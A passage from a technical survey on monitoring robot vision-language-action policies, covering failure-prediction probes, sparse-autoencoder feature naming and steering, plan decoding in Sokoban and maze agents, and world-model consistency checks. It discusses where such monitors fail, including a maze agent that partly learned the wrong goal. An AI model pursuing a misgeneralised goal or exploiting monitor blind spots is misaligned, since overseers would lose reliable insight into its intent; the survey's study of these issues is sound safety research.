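| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| π0 (a reproduction), SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

In simulation, SAFE-MLP averaged 0.78 on unseen tasks. The best alternative averaged 0.74 by measuring how close the same activations were to those from past successes and failures. On unseen tasks with the real arm, a similar distance measure scored 0.60, slightly better than SAFE-LSTM. ActProbe, which uses only motor commands, later beat SAFE on the first quarter of simulated rollouts, so internal activity isn't always better for detecting failures.

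### What SAFE's scores may contain

A detector that used only elapsed time would not do well in these tests. LIBERO ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so Gu and colleagues compared all runs of a task at the length of its shortest one. In the other two tests, every run of a task lasted equally long, whether or not the robot succeeded. The AUROC in those two tests measures detection more than early warning, because it covers the whole run and the task is visibly done or not done by the end.

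Task difficulty is harder to exclude. According to *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026), OpenVLA succeeds in 80 percent of its runs on the LIBERO-10 task of putting a book in a desk caddy, and in 12 percent on the task of putting two moka pots on the stove. On 50 runs of each task, a probe that only told the two tasks apart would have an AUROC of 0.84, even with no information about how any particular run was going.

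On LIBERO, SAFE flagged 40 percent of π0-FAST's failures after the first timestep, when the robot had barely moved. The probe was probably responding to the task or the starting layout, though Gu and colleagues present this as forecasting. Their real-arm test avoids this problem because every task had as many failures as successes. The AUROC on seen tasks was still 0.87, so the probe had picked up something about the runs themselves, but little of it carried over to new tasks. Gu and colleagues suspect the real tasks were too varied for their failures to have much in common.

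A cleaner test compares runs only with other runs of the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a study of language-model agents, computes AUROC within each task and never puts runs of the same task in both the training and the test data.

The false-alarm guarantee also weakened on unseen tasks. The rate at which SAFE flagged successful runs stayed close to its target in two of the five tests and exceeded it in the other three.

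### Which moments of a failed run count

SAFE labels every moment of a failed run as failure. If a robot picks up a carrot cleanly and then misses the bowl, the clean grasp becomes an example of failing. Park and colleagues make a weaker assumption in their detector, Hide-and-Seek: the worst moment of a failed run should score higher than the worst moment of a successful one. For each pair of runs, the main part of their loss is

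max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run)

They set the margin *m* to 1. If the failed run peaks at 0.7 and the successful run at 0.4, the loss is 0.7. The loss reaches zero only when the failed run peaks at 1 and the successful run at 0.

Another part of the loss treats the sharpest jump in the score during a failed run as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after the jump above the average before it. Park and colleagues add this part only after 50 passes through the training data, because the jump is meaningless until the detector has partly learned to score runs.

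The training data did not include failure start times, but the jumps came at about the right time. With OpenVLA, the jump came 42 percent of the way through a run on average. In GPT-5.2's annotations of the videos, failure began at 40 percent on average, and human raters agreed with its timings in 91 percent of their judgements. Because the 42 and 40 percent figures are averages, the jump in a single run could be much further from the start of failure.

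Hide-and-Seek reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83 with OpenVLA and 0.89 with π0 on LIBERO-10's unseen tasks, compared with 0.78 and 0.80 for SAFE-MLP. On a real arm running π0.5, it scored 0.91 on unseen block-moving tasks and 0.97 on unseen kitchen tasks, where SAFE-MLP scored 0.80 and 0.88. The real-arm tests were small, with one task in four held out and 40 test rollouts.

An alarm at any point in a failed run counts toward these scores, so elapsed time may explain part of the LIBERO results. It probably doesn't explain most of them, since on average the alarms came slightly before the annotated start of the failure.

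In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite, that a probe should not learn from activations recorded after a failure, because these teach it to recognise runs that have already failed rather than runs that are about to. Their probe, VLA-TuG, trains on failed runs only up to the moment of failure. On unseen tasks, this improved their measure of early detection by up to 30 percent over the strongest trained alternative. The method requires people to mark when each failure began, which they did for a dataset of 3,180 episodes.

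VLA-TuG also sets its threshold differently, to limit missed failures as well as false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues test candidate thresholds on both successful and failed calibration runs, and keep those for which they can be confident that the false-alarm rate stays below a chosen limit and the early-detection rate stays above another. On familiar tasks, both targets held whenever the procedure found a threshold that qualified. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in only 40 to 86 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 percent for the other detectors.

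### Alarms that come too late

SAFE-MLP adds up its scores, so its alarms tend to come late. Park and colleagues found that with OpenVLA on unseen tasks, the alarms came an average of 27 percent of the run's length after the failure had begun.

An alarm can come before the visible failure and still be useless if the robot can no longer recover. To measure when recovery becomes unlikely, Rogers and colleagues ran OpenVLA 500 times on LIBERO-10, saved simulator states along the way, and restarted the policy from those states to estimate how often it could still succeed. The *point of no return* is the earliest saved state from which the estimate stays at or below 10 percent for the rest of the run.

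Their probe is a logistic regression on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites internal activity as a few active features out of many. Before the point of no return it separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71 (95 percent interval 0.62 to 0.79). The choice of threshold made a large difference:

| Alarm threshold | Successful runs flagged | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning |
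|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

A run lasts at most 520 steps, so the warnings that do come leave plenty of time to act. But an overseer who can tolerate false alarms in one of every seven successful runs gets a usable warning for only a third of the failures. That fraction may be a slight underestimate, because it assumes that the same policy has to recover on its own, and a person could sometimes recover from a position in which OpenVLA can't.

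### Doing without recorded failures

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids collecting failures. It measures how far the activations just before the last layer lie from those that the policy's fine-tuning data produces. In a flow-matching policy, the activations also depend on the random noise from which each chunk starts. The method therefore reuses one noise sample for every observation, so that any difference comes from the observation.

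Their measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

d = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where *f* is the list of activations, μ is its average over the fine-tuning data, and the matrix Σ records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. With a single activation that averages 10 and has a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 16 gives (6/2)² = 9. They compute the distance separately for each position in the action chunk and keep the largest.

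VLA-FAIL pairs this distance with a check on whether successive chunks agree. The check resembles Sentinel's but uses only the chunk the policy has already produced. It divides the disagreement by the movement's speed, because a small mismatch matters more in slow, precise work. Either score can trigger the alarm, and together they add one to three milliseconds to each decision.

Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real tasks with about 80 rollouts each. VLA-FAIL's average precision ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. The consistency check, which uses no internal activity, often did better alone. On a kitchen task with π0.5, it scored 0.99 and the distance scored 0.62. The distance tended to respond earlier, and it did better when the policy kept retrying the same action or fell back on a default movement that didn't fit the scene.

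### A coming failure or a changed scene

A probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies failure in the recordings. If most of the failures happened in poor light, a probe that detected only poor light would appear to detect failure. Mahato and Ren (2026) examined this problem with a deliberately simple probe in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*.

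They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks, with 100 runs in each condition. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57 to 17 percent. They then trained a logistic regression on activity in layer 16 of 32 to identify the last steps before a failure. It ranked the steps within failed runs with an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much OpenVLA's actions changed when the image moved slightly scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

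Every step in that comparison comes from a run with the rectangle, so detecting the rectangle alone could not have produced 0.972. But the test runs repeated the tasks, starting positions and random seed of the training runs, so the visual disturbance was also the same. The probe may have learned what the scene looks like shortly before failure in these set-ups. Mahato and Ren therefore call the result retrospective separability and don't claim prediction.

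Without refitting, the same probe reached an AUROC of 0.689 on runs in which the camera image shifted about. A probe that detected only the rectangle would not have scored this well, but one that detected bad images in general might have, and so might one that tracked progress through the task. The probe could not be tested on runs with changed colours because none of the 100 failed, which is odd given that 43 of the undisturbed runs did.

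Despite its AUROC of 0.972, the probe gave 3.32 warnings per episode in undisturbed runs, with a threshold that Mahato and Ren had set on those same runs. OpenVLA fails often enough without any disturbance that some of these warnings may have been correct. Mahato and Ren recommend repeating the test with new starting positions and seeds. They also recommend comparing the probe with one that gets only the images, to find out whether the internal activity adds anything.

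Other studies have tried different controls:

- Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, predicted π0.5's failures from the confidence of a probe for the arm's direction of movement. They compared it with a probe trained on random labels, and found that the signal depended on meaningful ones.
- *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that a probe on an untrained copy of π0.5's action network fell to chance. It also tested a clock that raises an alarm once an attempt outlasts 95 percent of the successful ones. The clock responded 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, and the monitor 10 to 28 steps after.
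- Rogers and colleagues compared their probe at each step with a guess of whichever outcome was commoner among the runs still going. The probe did better in the early and middle parts of the run.
- Park and colleagues let every real-robot failure arise from the policy itself. They disturbed nothing, so the detector could not learn the signs of a disturbance.

Training a probe on random labels shows whether it is flexible enough to fit anything, and training one on an untrained network's activity shows whether the information it uses comes straight from the image. Neither test would reveal that the detector is picking up poor light rather than failure, because the light would still correlate with the true labels and the trained network would still represent it. To check for this, the developer needs examples of failures in good light and successes in bad light.

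### When the policy changes

A probe is fitted to particular activations in one network. Further training can change what those activations represent, and the probe will still produce scores, but they may no longer mean much. Gu and colleagues trained separate detectors for two copies of π0 because the copies, which had been trained for different robots, had different internal representations. VLA-FAIL's averages also apply to only one fine-tuned network, and computing them took about an hour for a single task.

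Refitting the detector takes only minutes, but collecting rollouts takes much longer. SAFE's test on a real robot arm used 780 rollouts, and an updated policy needs new ones because it may fail in new ways. Collection also slows as the policy improves, because failures become rarer. At a failure rate of 2 percent, collecting 30 failures takes about 1,500 runs per task.

### Harm during a successful task

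These probes learn what counts as failure from labels that record only whether the robot completed the task. Suppose the kitchen robot brings the mug to the table but swings it past a child's face on the way. The run is labeled a success, so SAFE's loss pushes the failure score down at every moment, including during the swing. Hide-and-Seek's main loss pushes down the highest score in a successful run, so if the swing stood out at first, training would suppress its score first. VLA-FAIL uses no labels and would respond only if the swing was unlike the fine-tuning data.

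Developers can label more kinds of failure. Mahato and Ren's automatic labels include picking up the wrong object, which a simulator can check because it tracks each object's identity. Podolinsky and colleagues train VLA-TuG to predict which of ten kinds of failure is coming. Someone still has to think of each harm and record examples of it before it can be labeled.

With the jar of hot fat, a probe has one advantage over a monitor that sees only commands, because the policy's internal activity may differ between a jar and a mug even when the movement doesn't. If the probe's training failures included wrong objects, it might raise the alarm before the gripper closed. If they were all slips and stalls, the probe wasn't trained to score a jar highly, and a smooth, confident reach for it probably produces much the same activity as a successful run. Seligmann and colleagues say that VLA-FAIL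 can likewise miss a policy that confidently ignores its instruction.

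## Reading goals and plans inside the policy

An overseer can't learn from a failure score what the robot is trying to fetch. Somewhere between the camera image and the motor commands, the network computes where the arm will go, and researchers have tried to find that target in its internal activity.

A network can represent something without using it, so a probe that decodes "mug" from the activations shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the agent's behaviour depends on that information, researchers change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes as the label predicts.

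### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The clearest results come from small agents that play games. In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent that outputs only moves and has no built-in model of the game. Its network carries activity over from one move to the next and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

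For every square, they looked for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). The labels come from what the agent went on to do, so a probe trained on them reads the agent's own plan rather than the best solution.

Each layer of the network keeps 32 numbers for every square. The probe takes a weighted sum of these for each of the five values and picks the value with the highest total. It has 160 weights, too few to work out a plan by itself. Bush and colleagues trained it on 3,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000 others. The probe did far better than one that received only the board, and it hardly improved when it also received the activity for neighbouring squares. The decoded arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets, although some had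 gaps. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the decoded plan became more accurate as the network kept computing.

They then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result, where the agent normally takes the short one. At squares on the short route they added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activity, and at the start of the long route they added the weights for the right direction. A trial counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level the long way. For comparison, they added random weights of about the same size. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type:

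| Layer | Agent's own route, probe weights | Agent's own route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random results varied widely between sets of weights, but the gap is large enough to conclude that the agent uses the plan the probe reads. This was easier than it would be on a robot, because the network's layout matches the board square by square and the researchers knew in advance what a plan would consist of. They found similar signs in an agent with a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but left open whether agents in general learn to plan like this.

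### A maze agent with two targets

The goal in Sokoban was already known, but *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that had partly learned the wrong goal. It was one of several agents that Langosco and colleagues, whose CoinRun agent ran past the coin, had trained to find cheese in a maze. During this agent's training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

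Mini and colleagues focused on *decision squares*, where the path to the cheese diverges from the path to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes with such a square, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. A logistic regression on three distances, including the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The agent's target therefore depended partly on the maze's layout, and the agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close to the decision square.

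One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a coarse map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them by eye and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. To test these 11, they replaced the channels' activity with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

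They also set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of these channels, to a large value. The agent then often walked to the matching spot and ignored the real cheese, mainly when the spot was near its usual route to the top right. Editing all 11 channels steered the agent slightly better. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

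The corner is the more important target for an overseer, but Mini and colleagues did not find channels for it. They could strengthen the agent's tendency to go there by adding the difference in activity between two mazes whose top-right ends were at different heights, but subtracting the same difference did not weaken it. An overseer who watched only the 11 cheese channels would probably have seen the cheese's position clearly even on runs in which the agent ignored the cheese.

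### Steering robot policies by the names of neurons

Robot policies are much larger than these agents, and they have no board to which their activity corresponds. However, most VLAs started out as models of images and text, and Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used this to label individual neurons. Part of each layer's output is a sum

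a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

in which each *w* is a fixed list of numbers that belongs to one neuron, and each *a* is that neuron's activity for the current input. The lists have the same form as the network's final output, so one can compute which words each neuron makes more likely. If "slow" and similar words come out on top, the neuron gets the label "slow". Häon and colleagues then held a group of neurons with similar labels at a fixed activity while the policy ran.

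In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved 28 percent farther on average with "fast" neurons kept active than with "slow" ones. On a real arm running π0-FAST, the "low" group produced the lowest carrying paths in ten runs. The "slow" group produced commands for the smallest movements, but in this test the arm executed only the unaltered commands. The "high" and "fast" groups barely differed from no intervention.

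These labels are not stable. A neuron associated with "up" in one model or task may do something else in another, and a "slow" group can mix careful movement with being stuck. The labels also describe how a robot moves, so they don't show whether it is fetching the right object.

### How MIND names features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because a network represents more facts than it has neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these facts. In November 2026, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* introduced MIND, a monitor designed by Ahmed, Nag and colleagues at the University of New Hampshire. MIND uses a sparse autoencoder to look for features that match human concepts, then builds an alarm from them.

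MIND works on one token at a time. A token is a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or a part of the coming action, and the policy holds a list of activations *x* for each. The autoencoder's encoder turns *x* into a strength αᵢ for every feature, with negative values set to zero. The decoder adds up the features' directions *uᵢ*, weighted by those strengths and with a constant *b*, to get a reconstruction x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … Training minimises

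‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises nonzero strengths, which drives most of them to zero. Suppose *x* is (3, 4), *b* is zero and λ is 0.1. Two features along the axes can reconstruct *x* exactly with strengths 3 and 4, giving a penalty of 0.7. A single feature along (0.6, 0.8) can do the same with strength 5, giving a penalty of 0.5. If activations like (3, 4) are common in the recordings, training favours the single feature.

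On OpenVLA, each autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which 40 to 50 are active at any one token. The reconstruction is incomplete, and on one of the simulated task suites it left 22 percent of the variation in the activations unexplained when the robot started from new positions.

Ahmed and colleagues fix a list of concepts before they look at any feature. Some concepts describe the present state, such as "bowl grasped". Others describe the next action, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator labels every frame with these concepts, and two ratios measure how well a feature fits one of them:

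precision = (times the feature is on and the concept is true) / (times the feature is on)

recall = (times the feature is on and the concept is true) / (times the concept is true)

A concept can become a feature's name if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05 and the feature has been on at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall is used. For example, suppose a feature is on 200 times, the gripper is about to close in 190 of those cases, and the gripper is about to close 1,000 times in all. Precision is 0.95 and recall is 0.19, so the feature can take the name "gripper closing next". The name must then pass the same test on episodes that weren't used to choose it.

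Passing shows that a feature is readable. To find out whether the policy uses it, Ahmed and colleagues *clamp* it, holding it at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength while the robot runs. If clamping the "arm going down next" feature sends the arm down, the policy's movements depend on it.

### From features to an explanation

The alarm keeps five numbers for each named feature. They are whether it is on now, how often it was on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it recently switched on or off. In its basic form the alarm multiplies each number *z* by a learned weight *w* and adds up the results to get a score *s*. The difference from the average score s̄ in successful runs then splits exactly into one part per number:

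s − s̄ = w₁(z₁ − z̄₁) + w₂(z₂ − z̄₂) + …

where each z̄ is that number's average in successful runs. Suppose "gripper closing next" was on in 60 percent of the last 16 frames, compared with 10 percent in an average successful run, and its weight is 4. It adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the score. If "bowl grasped" was never on, compared with the usual 40 percent, and its weight is −3, it adds −3 × (−0.4) = 1.2. An overseer can therefore see which concepts raised the alarm and by how much.

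Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to put a black bowl on a plate. Their example has only six features, with these strengths at one moment:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| Gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| Gripper closing next | 1.2 |
| Bowl grasped | 0 |
| Bowl lifted | 0 |
| Arm going down next | 0.5 |

Somebody watching the robot would see the gripper close short of the bowl but couldn't tell whether the policy had misjudged the bowl's position or had decided to close too early. In the table, "gripper closing next" is on and "gripper near the bowl" is off, so MIND attributes the failure to an early decision to close. A small language model turns the record into a sentence for the overseer.

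This comes closer to a stated reason than anything in the monitors so far, but half of it depends on a feature being off. With a recall floor of 0.05, a named feature may stay off in up to 95 percent of the cases where its concept is true. Such misses are less likely because the alarm counts even weak activity and several features can share a name. Still, "closing next is on" is better evidence than "near the bowl is off".

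### How well MIND works

Ahmed and colleagues tested clamping on fourteen motion concepts in OpenVLA. For twelve of them, clamping one feature raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent. Clamping other features, or adding a random direction of the same size, never raised the share by more than 8 percentage points. The other two concepts both involved moving down, and the share rose from about 35 percent to 68 percent on one task and 54 percent on another.

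On π0.5, clamping moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Holding on the feature named for +x movement reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 percent. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal with probes they had trained on labels, so the autoencoder isn't at fault. A feature can predict a movement almost perfectly while pushing the arm the other way, so an overseer who turned off a feature to stop a movement could strengthen that movement.

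In simulation, the alarm detected π0.5's failures with an AUROC of 0.991, in a test with 77 failures and 88 successes. The same kind of monitor scored 0.988 on the full activations, without named features, so restricting the alarm to named features did not reduce its accuracy. However, the version that scored 0.991 uses decision trees, and only the linear version's score splits exactly into feature contributions. On OpenVLA, the linear version scored between 0.89 and 1.00.

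Ahmed and colleagues scored only the opening frames on another VLA, LingBot-VLA, to keep run length from inflating the figures. The AUROC was 0.72 for pressing a bell and 0.58 for lifting a pot, where most failures happened after those frames.

The explanations were less accurate than the alarms. The language model's notes mostly matched MIND's record, but they gave the correct failure type for only 15 of 48 failures on OpenVLA, about as many as a simple rule using the same record. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to their list of concepts, which doesn't include the stages needed to distinguish the types of failure.

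Results on a physical robot were much weaker. The robot failed 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot and then a lid on a stove, and 14 of 22 attempts to stack cups. The main alarm had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.60 on these tasks, with intervals that included chance performance. The best of several alternative versions reached 0.84 and 0.70, and caught 8 of the 11 stove failures with one false alarm in 8 successes. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the recordings contain little failure data to learn from. Ahmed and colleagues did not try clamping on the physical robot.

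### Memorised features

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) had reached a more pessimistic conclusion eight months earlier in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. They sampled 120 features from π0.5 and OpenVLA and could interpret 95 of them. But most features responded to a single scene or recorded demonstration, typically staying active for most of it. Few responded to an event, such as a grasp, wherever it happened.

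To count general and memorised features, the researchers labelled 15 clear examples of each by hand and trained a logistic regression on four measures, including how many episodes a feature appears in and how long it stays on. For one layer of π0.5, after training on the small LIBERO dataset, the regression classified only 32 of 2,044 features as general and the other 98.4 percent as memorised. The memorised share averaged 89 percent across layers after training on DROID, a much more varied set of real recordings, and 99.6 percent on OpenVLA.

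The exact percentages depend on a classifier trained on 30 easy cases, and Swann and colleagues note that the classifier counts some general but rare features as memorised. The comparison between datasets is more reliable and suggests that more varied training data leads to more general features.

Some of the general features affected behaviour in simulation. When Swann and colleagues strengthened a feature that normally activates just before a grasp, the arm hovered over the object without picking it up. When they strengthened one that activates while the robot carries something, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing the basket out of the way. The second feature also grows stronger as the arm nears the place where it will put the object, so it is about as close to a readable target as these studies have found in a VLA.

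Ahmed and colleagues reply that the pessimistic count comes from the method. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a frame before training the autoencoder, and a person then named each feature by looking at examples. MIND keeps the tokens separate and tests every name on new episodes.

There is independent evidence that averaging loses something important. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced π0.5's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and let the policy continue. When they had averaged over the action tokens, the success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 percent, even though the reconstruction explained more than 95 percent of the variation. Some other VLAs tolerated averaging, and Swann and colleagues also averaged over image and instruction tokens, so the result doesn't apply exactly to their work.

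But MIND's own counts are compatible with the pessimistic finding that most features are memorised. On OpenVLA, at most 59 of an autoencoder's 16,384 features (under 0.4 percent) kept the same names at new starting positions, though others may be general in ways that the list of concepts doesn't cover. Ahmed and colleagues do show that general features exist and that one can find them reliably.

### An object or a place

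Grant and colleagues raise a problem that affects all the steering studies. Each object usually sits in the same place in the training data, so any feature that responds to the object also responds to the place. Strengthening that feature sends the arm to the same spot whether the policy is aiming at the object or the place.

They tried to separate the two by recording a policy's activity during one task and inserting it while the policy faced another. In 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes, π0.5 moved along the path of the recorded task, whatever was in front of it. On a real arm, they replayed recorded activity after moving the original block 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs, the gripper closed where the block had been, and it picked up the wrong block if one was there.

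Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies run motor programs tied to coordinates, but their results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. In π0.5, they inserted the activity into the last two of the 18 layers of the action expert, the part that generates movements. The network has largely determined the motor commands by that point, so replaying the activity would reproduce the old path even in a policy that had originally located the object by sight.

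Moving the objects without altering the network is a more direct test, but the results conflict. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which π0.5 succeeded at most 38 percent of the time after small changes in position. When Ahmed and colleagues rotated every loose object and moved it by up to 13 centimetres, π0.5 still completed 280 of 400 attempts (70 percent). π0.5 evidently tracks objects to some extent, which probably depends on the task.

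The experiments with instructions show most clearly that information can be decoded from a policy even when the policy doesn't use it. Grant and colleagues could easily decode the instruction from the activity of every VLA they tested. But on one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, succeeded 96 percent of the time with no instruction at all, compared with 99 percent with the right one. The scene alone determined what the robot did on those tasks, so an overseer who decoded "alphabet soup" from the network would have learned what someone had typed but almost nothing about why the arm moved.

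Clamping helps with this, but it shows only that pushing a feature hard changes the behaviour, not that the policy relies on the feature at ordinary strengths. To test that, researchers have to remove the feature and see what the robot can no longer do. Grant and colleagues report that another team lowered the success of OpenVLA and π0.5 by suppressing features linked to particular events. But Swann and colleagues report that many features with a clear meaning had little or no predictable effect when strengthened. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same problem in models of images and text, where most features were hard to interpret, hard to steer with, or both.

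### Looking for the mug

Suppose the kitchen robot's developers apply MIND's naming rule to their recordings, in which the mug is beside the kettle 99 times out of 100. One feature comes on whenever the gripper is near the spot beside the kettle. Their list contains "gripper near mug" but not "gripper near the spot beside the kettle", because nobody thought of it. The feature's precision for "gripper near mug" is 0.99, so it gets that name. The name also passes the test on held-out recordings from the same kitchen. On the morning with the jar, the feature comes on and the overseer reads "gripper near mug".

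Adding the spot to the list wouldn't show which name is right, since both would pass. The developers need enough recordings in which the mug is away from its usual spot. With a precision floor of 0.9, the naming rule rejects "gripper near mug" only if the mug is missing in more than a tenth of the cases where the feature is on. If the mug was by the sink on 20 percent of mornings and the robot reached for the usual spot anyway, precision would fall to 0.8 and the name would fail. The maze agent's decision squares served the same purpose, and Mini and colleagues could generate thousands of them, but in a kitchen somebody has to move the mug to create such cases.

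Once the developers have moved the mug, they can watch where the arm goes, but reading the policy's internal activity could still help in two ways. First, they could use a few staged mornings to find a feature that follows the spot rather than the mug, then watch that feature in situations they didn't stage. Second, they could look through the features for suspicious ones without starting from a list. A feature that stays on through every run in this kitchen, whether or not a mug is in view, would be a reason to try moving things. Swann and colleagues propose an alert for when a policy relies on memorised features. Most features in these networks are memorised, so the alert would need a careful threshold, and nobody has tested one.

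MIND's concepts for decisions also cover only the near future. They describe the direction of the next movement and what the gripper will do within the current action chunk. "Arm moving left" and "gripper closing next" are equally true of a robot fetching a mug and one fetching a jar. The Sokoban probes could decode plans that ran to the end of the level because every plan could be represented as arrows on 64 squares, but a kitchen has no such grid. Developers could train a probe to predict which object the robot will be holding in 20 seconds, but in their recordings that object would nearly always be the mug.

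## Comparing the agent's predicted outcome with what happens

A world-action model (WAM) outputs part of its plan as a prediction of what the cameras will record while the robot moves, so an overseer doesn't need a probe to extract that part from the model's internal activity. The overseer can store the prediction before the arm moves and compare it with the real images a second or so later. If the two differ a lot, either the action went wrong or the network misjudged what the action would do. The overseer can also check sooner by feeding the same motor commands to a separately trained world model and comparing the two predictions.

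Unlike most probes, this check needs no recorded failures, because each new camera image shows what the WAM should have predicted. It only works with WAMs that generate predictions of the future while the robot runs, and not all of them do.

### Two ways to produce the video and the action

How much the video reveals about the action depends on how the network produces the two. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, describe two designs. A *joint-prediction* WAM generates both at once, from a single distribution:

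p(video, actions | past frames, joint positions, instruction)

An *inverse-dynamics* WAM generates the video first and then infers the actions from it, so its distribution splits into the two factors that Ye and colleagues write for DreamZero. With the joint positions included, the factor for the actions is

p(actions | past frames, video, joint positions)

Ruan and colleagues use Cosmos-Policy as their example of the joint design and LingBot-VA for the other design. They class DreamZero as a hybrid because it learns video and actions jointly but in effect infers its actions from the video at run time.

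The factor for the actions doesn't include the instruction, so the instruction can affect the arm's movement only through the predicted video. A joint design doesn't impose this constraint. Training encourages the video and the commands to match, but the network can still generate a video of one action and commands for another.

### Scoring the match

Ruan and colleagues measure what they call *action-state consistency* with the score

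c = exp(−0.1 *d*)

where *d* is the mean squared difference between the predicted image and the real one. They compare the images as latents, because small changes in individual pixels would otherwise add noise. A perfect prediction scores 1. The factor of 0.1 only sets the scale, since they use the score for ranking.

Each episode's score is relative to the average for its task, because some tasks are harder to predict than others. Successful episodes scored higher than failed ones, by 0.76 standard deviations for Cosmos-Policy on simulated kitchen tasks and by 0.99 for LingBot-VA on simulated two-armed tasks. A logistic regression using only this score separated successes from failures with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.88, respectively.

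These AUROCs leave out every task on which the failures scored higher on average, and an overseer wouldn't know whether to leave out a new task. The gaps of 0.76 and 0.99 standard deviations cover all the tasks. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.70 and 0.76. The scores summarise whole episodes, so they measure how well an overseer could sort finished runs rather than how early an alarm would come.

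### Background collapse

On some tasks, including turning on a kitchen tap, failed runs scored better than successful ones. In a typical case, the robot stalls, and the network generates a video that correctly shows almost nothing moving. Ruan and colleagues call this *background collapse*.

Suppose one robot successfully moves a pan across the counter, but the network predicts the pan's position slightly wrong, giving a distance of 2 and a score of exp(−0.2), or 0.82. Another robot has stalled in front of the tap, and a small prediction error gives a distance of 0.5 and a score of exp(−0.05), or 0.95. An alarm for scores below 0.9 would flag the robot that moved the pan and miss the one that stalled.

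To test this explanation, Ruan and colleagues measured how much the latent changed from one prediction to the next. The score tended to be lower when the scene changed more, with correlations of −0.47 for Cosmos-Policy and −0.35 for LingBot-VA. On the tasks where the score pointed the wrong way, the scene changed less and less as failed runs went on. Sometimes the policy had stopped as though the task were finished, and sometimes the object had left the camera's view.

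An overseer could also track motion and give little weight to a high score when the scene is still. But the scene may be still because the robot has finished, so a separate check is needed to tell whether the task is done.

### Videos of success, actions that fail

In *Achieve What You Imagined*, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a WAM's video with a second network's prediction instead of waiting for real images. They fine-tuned Cosmos 3, a joint WAM, on demonstrations of four tasks with a real arm: closing a laptop, putting a toy duck of a named colour into a basket, pushing a T-shaped block into position and nesting four cups.

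At four points during this training, they sampled 100 pairs of rollouts from 20 starting states. One rollout in each pair was the video that the WAM generated. To produce the other, they fed the WAM's motor commands into Ctrl-World, a world model that predicts the results of given commands. One classifier judged whether the last frame of each rollout showed a completed task.

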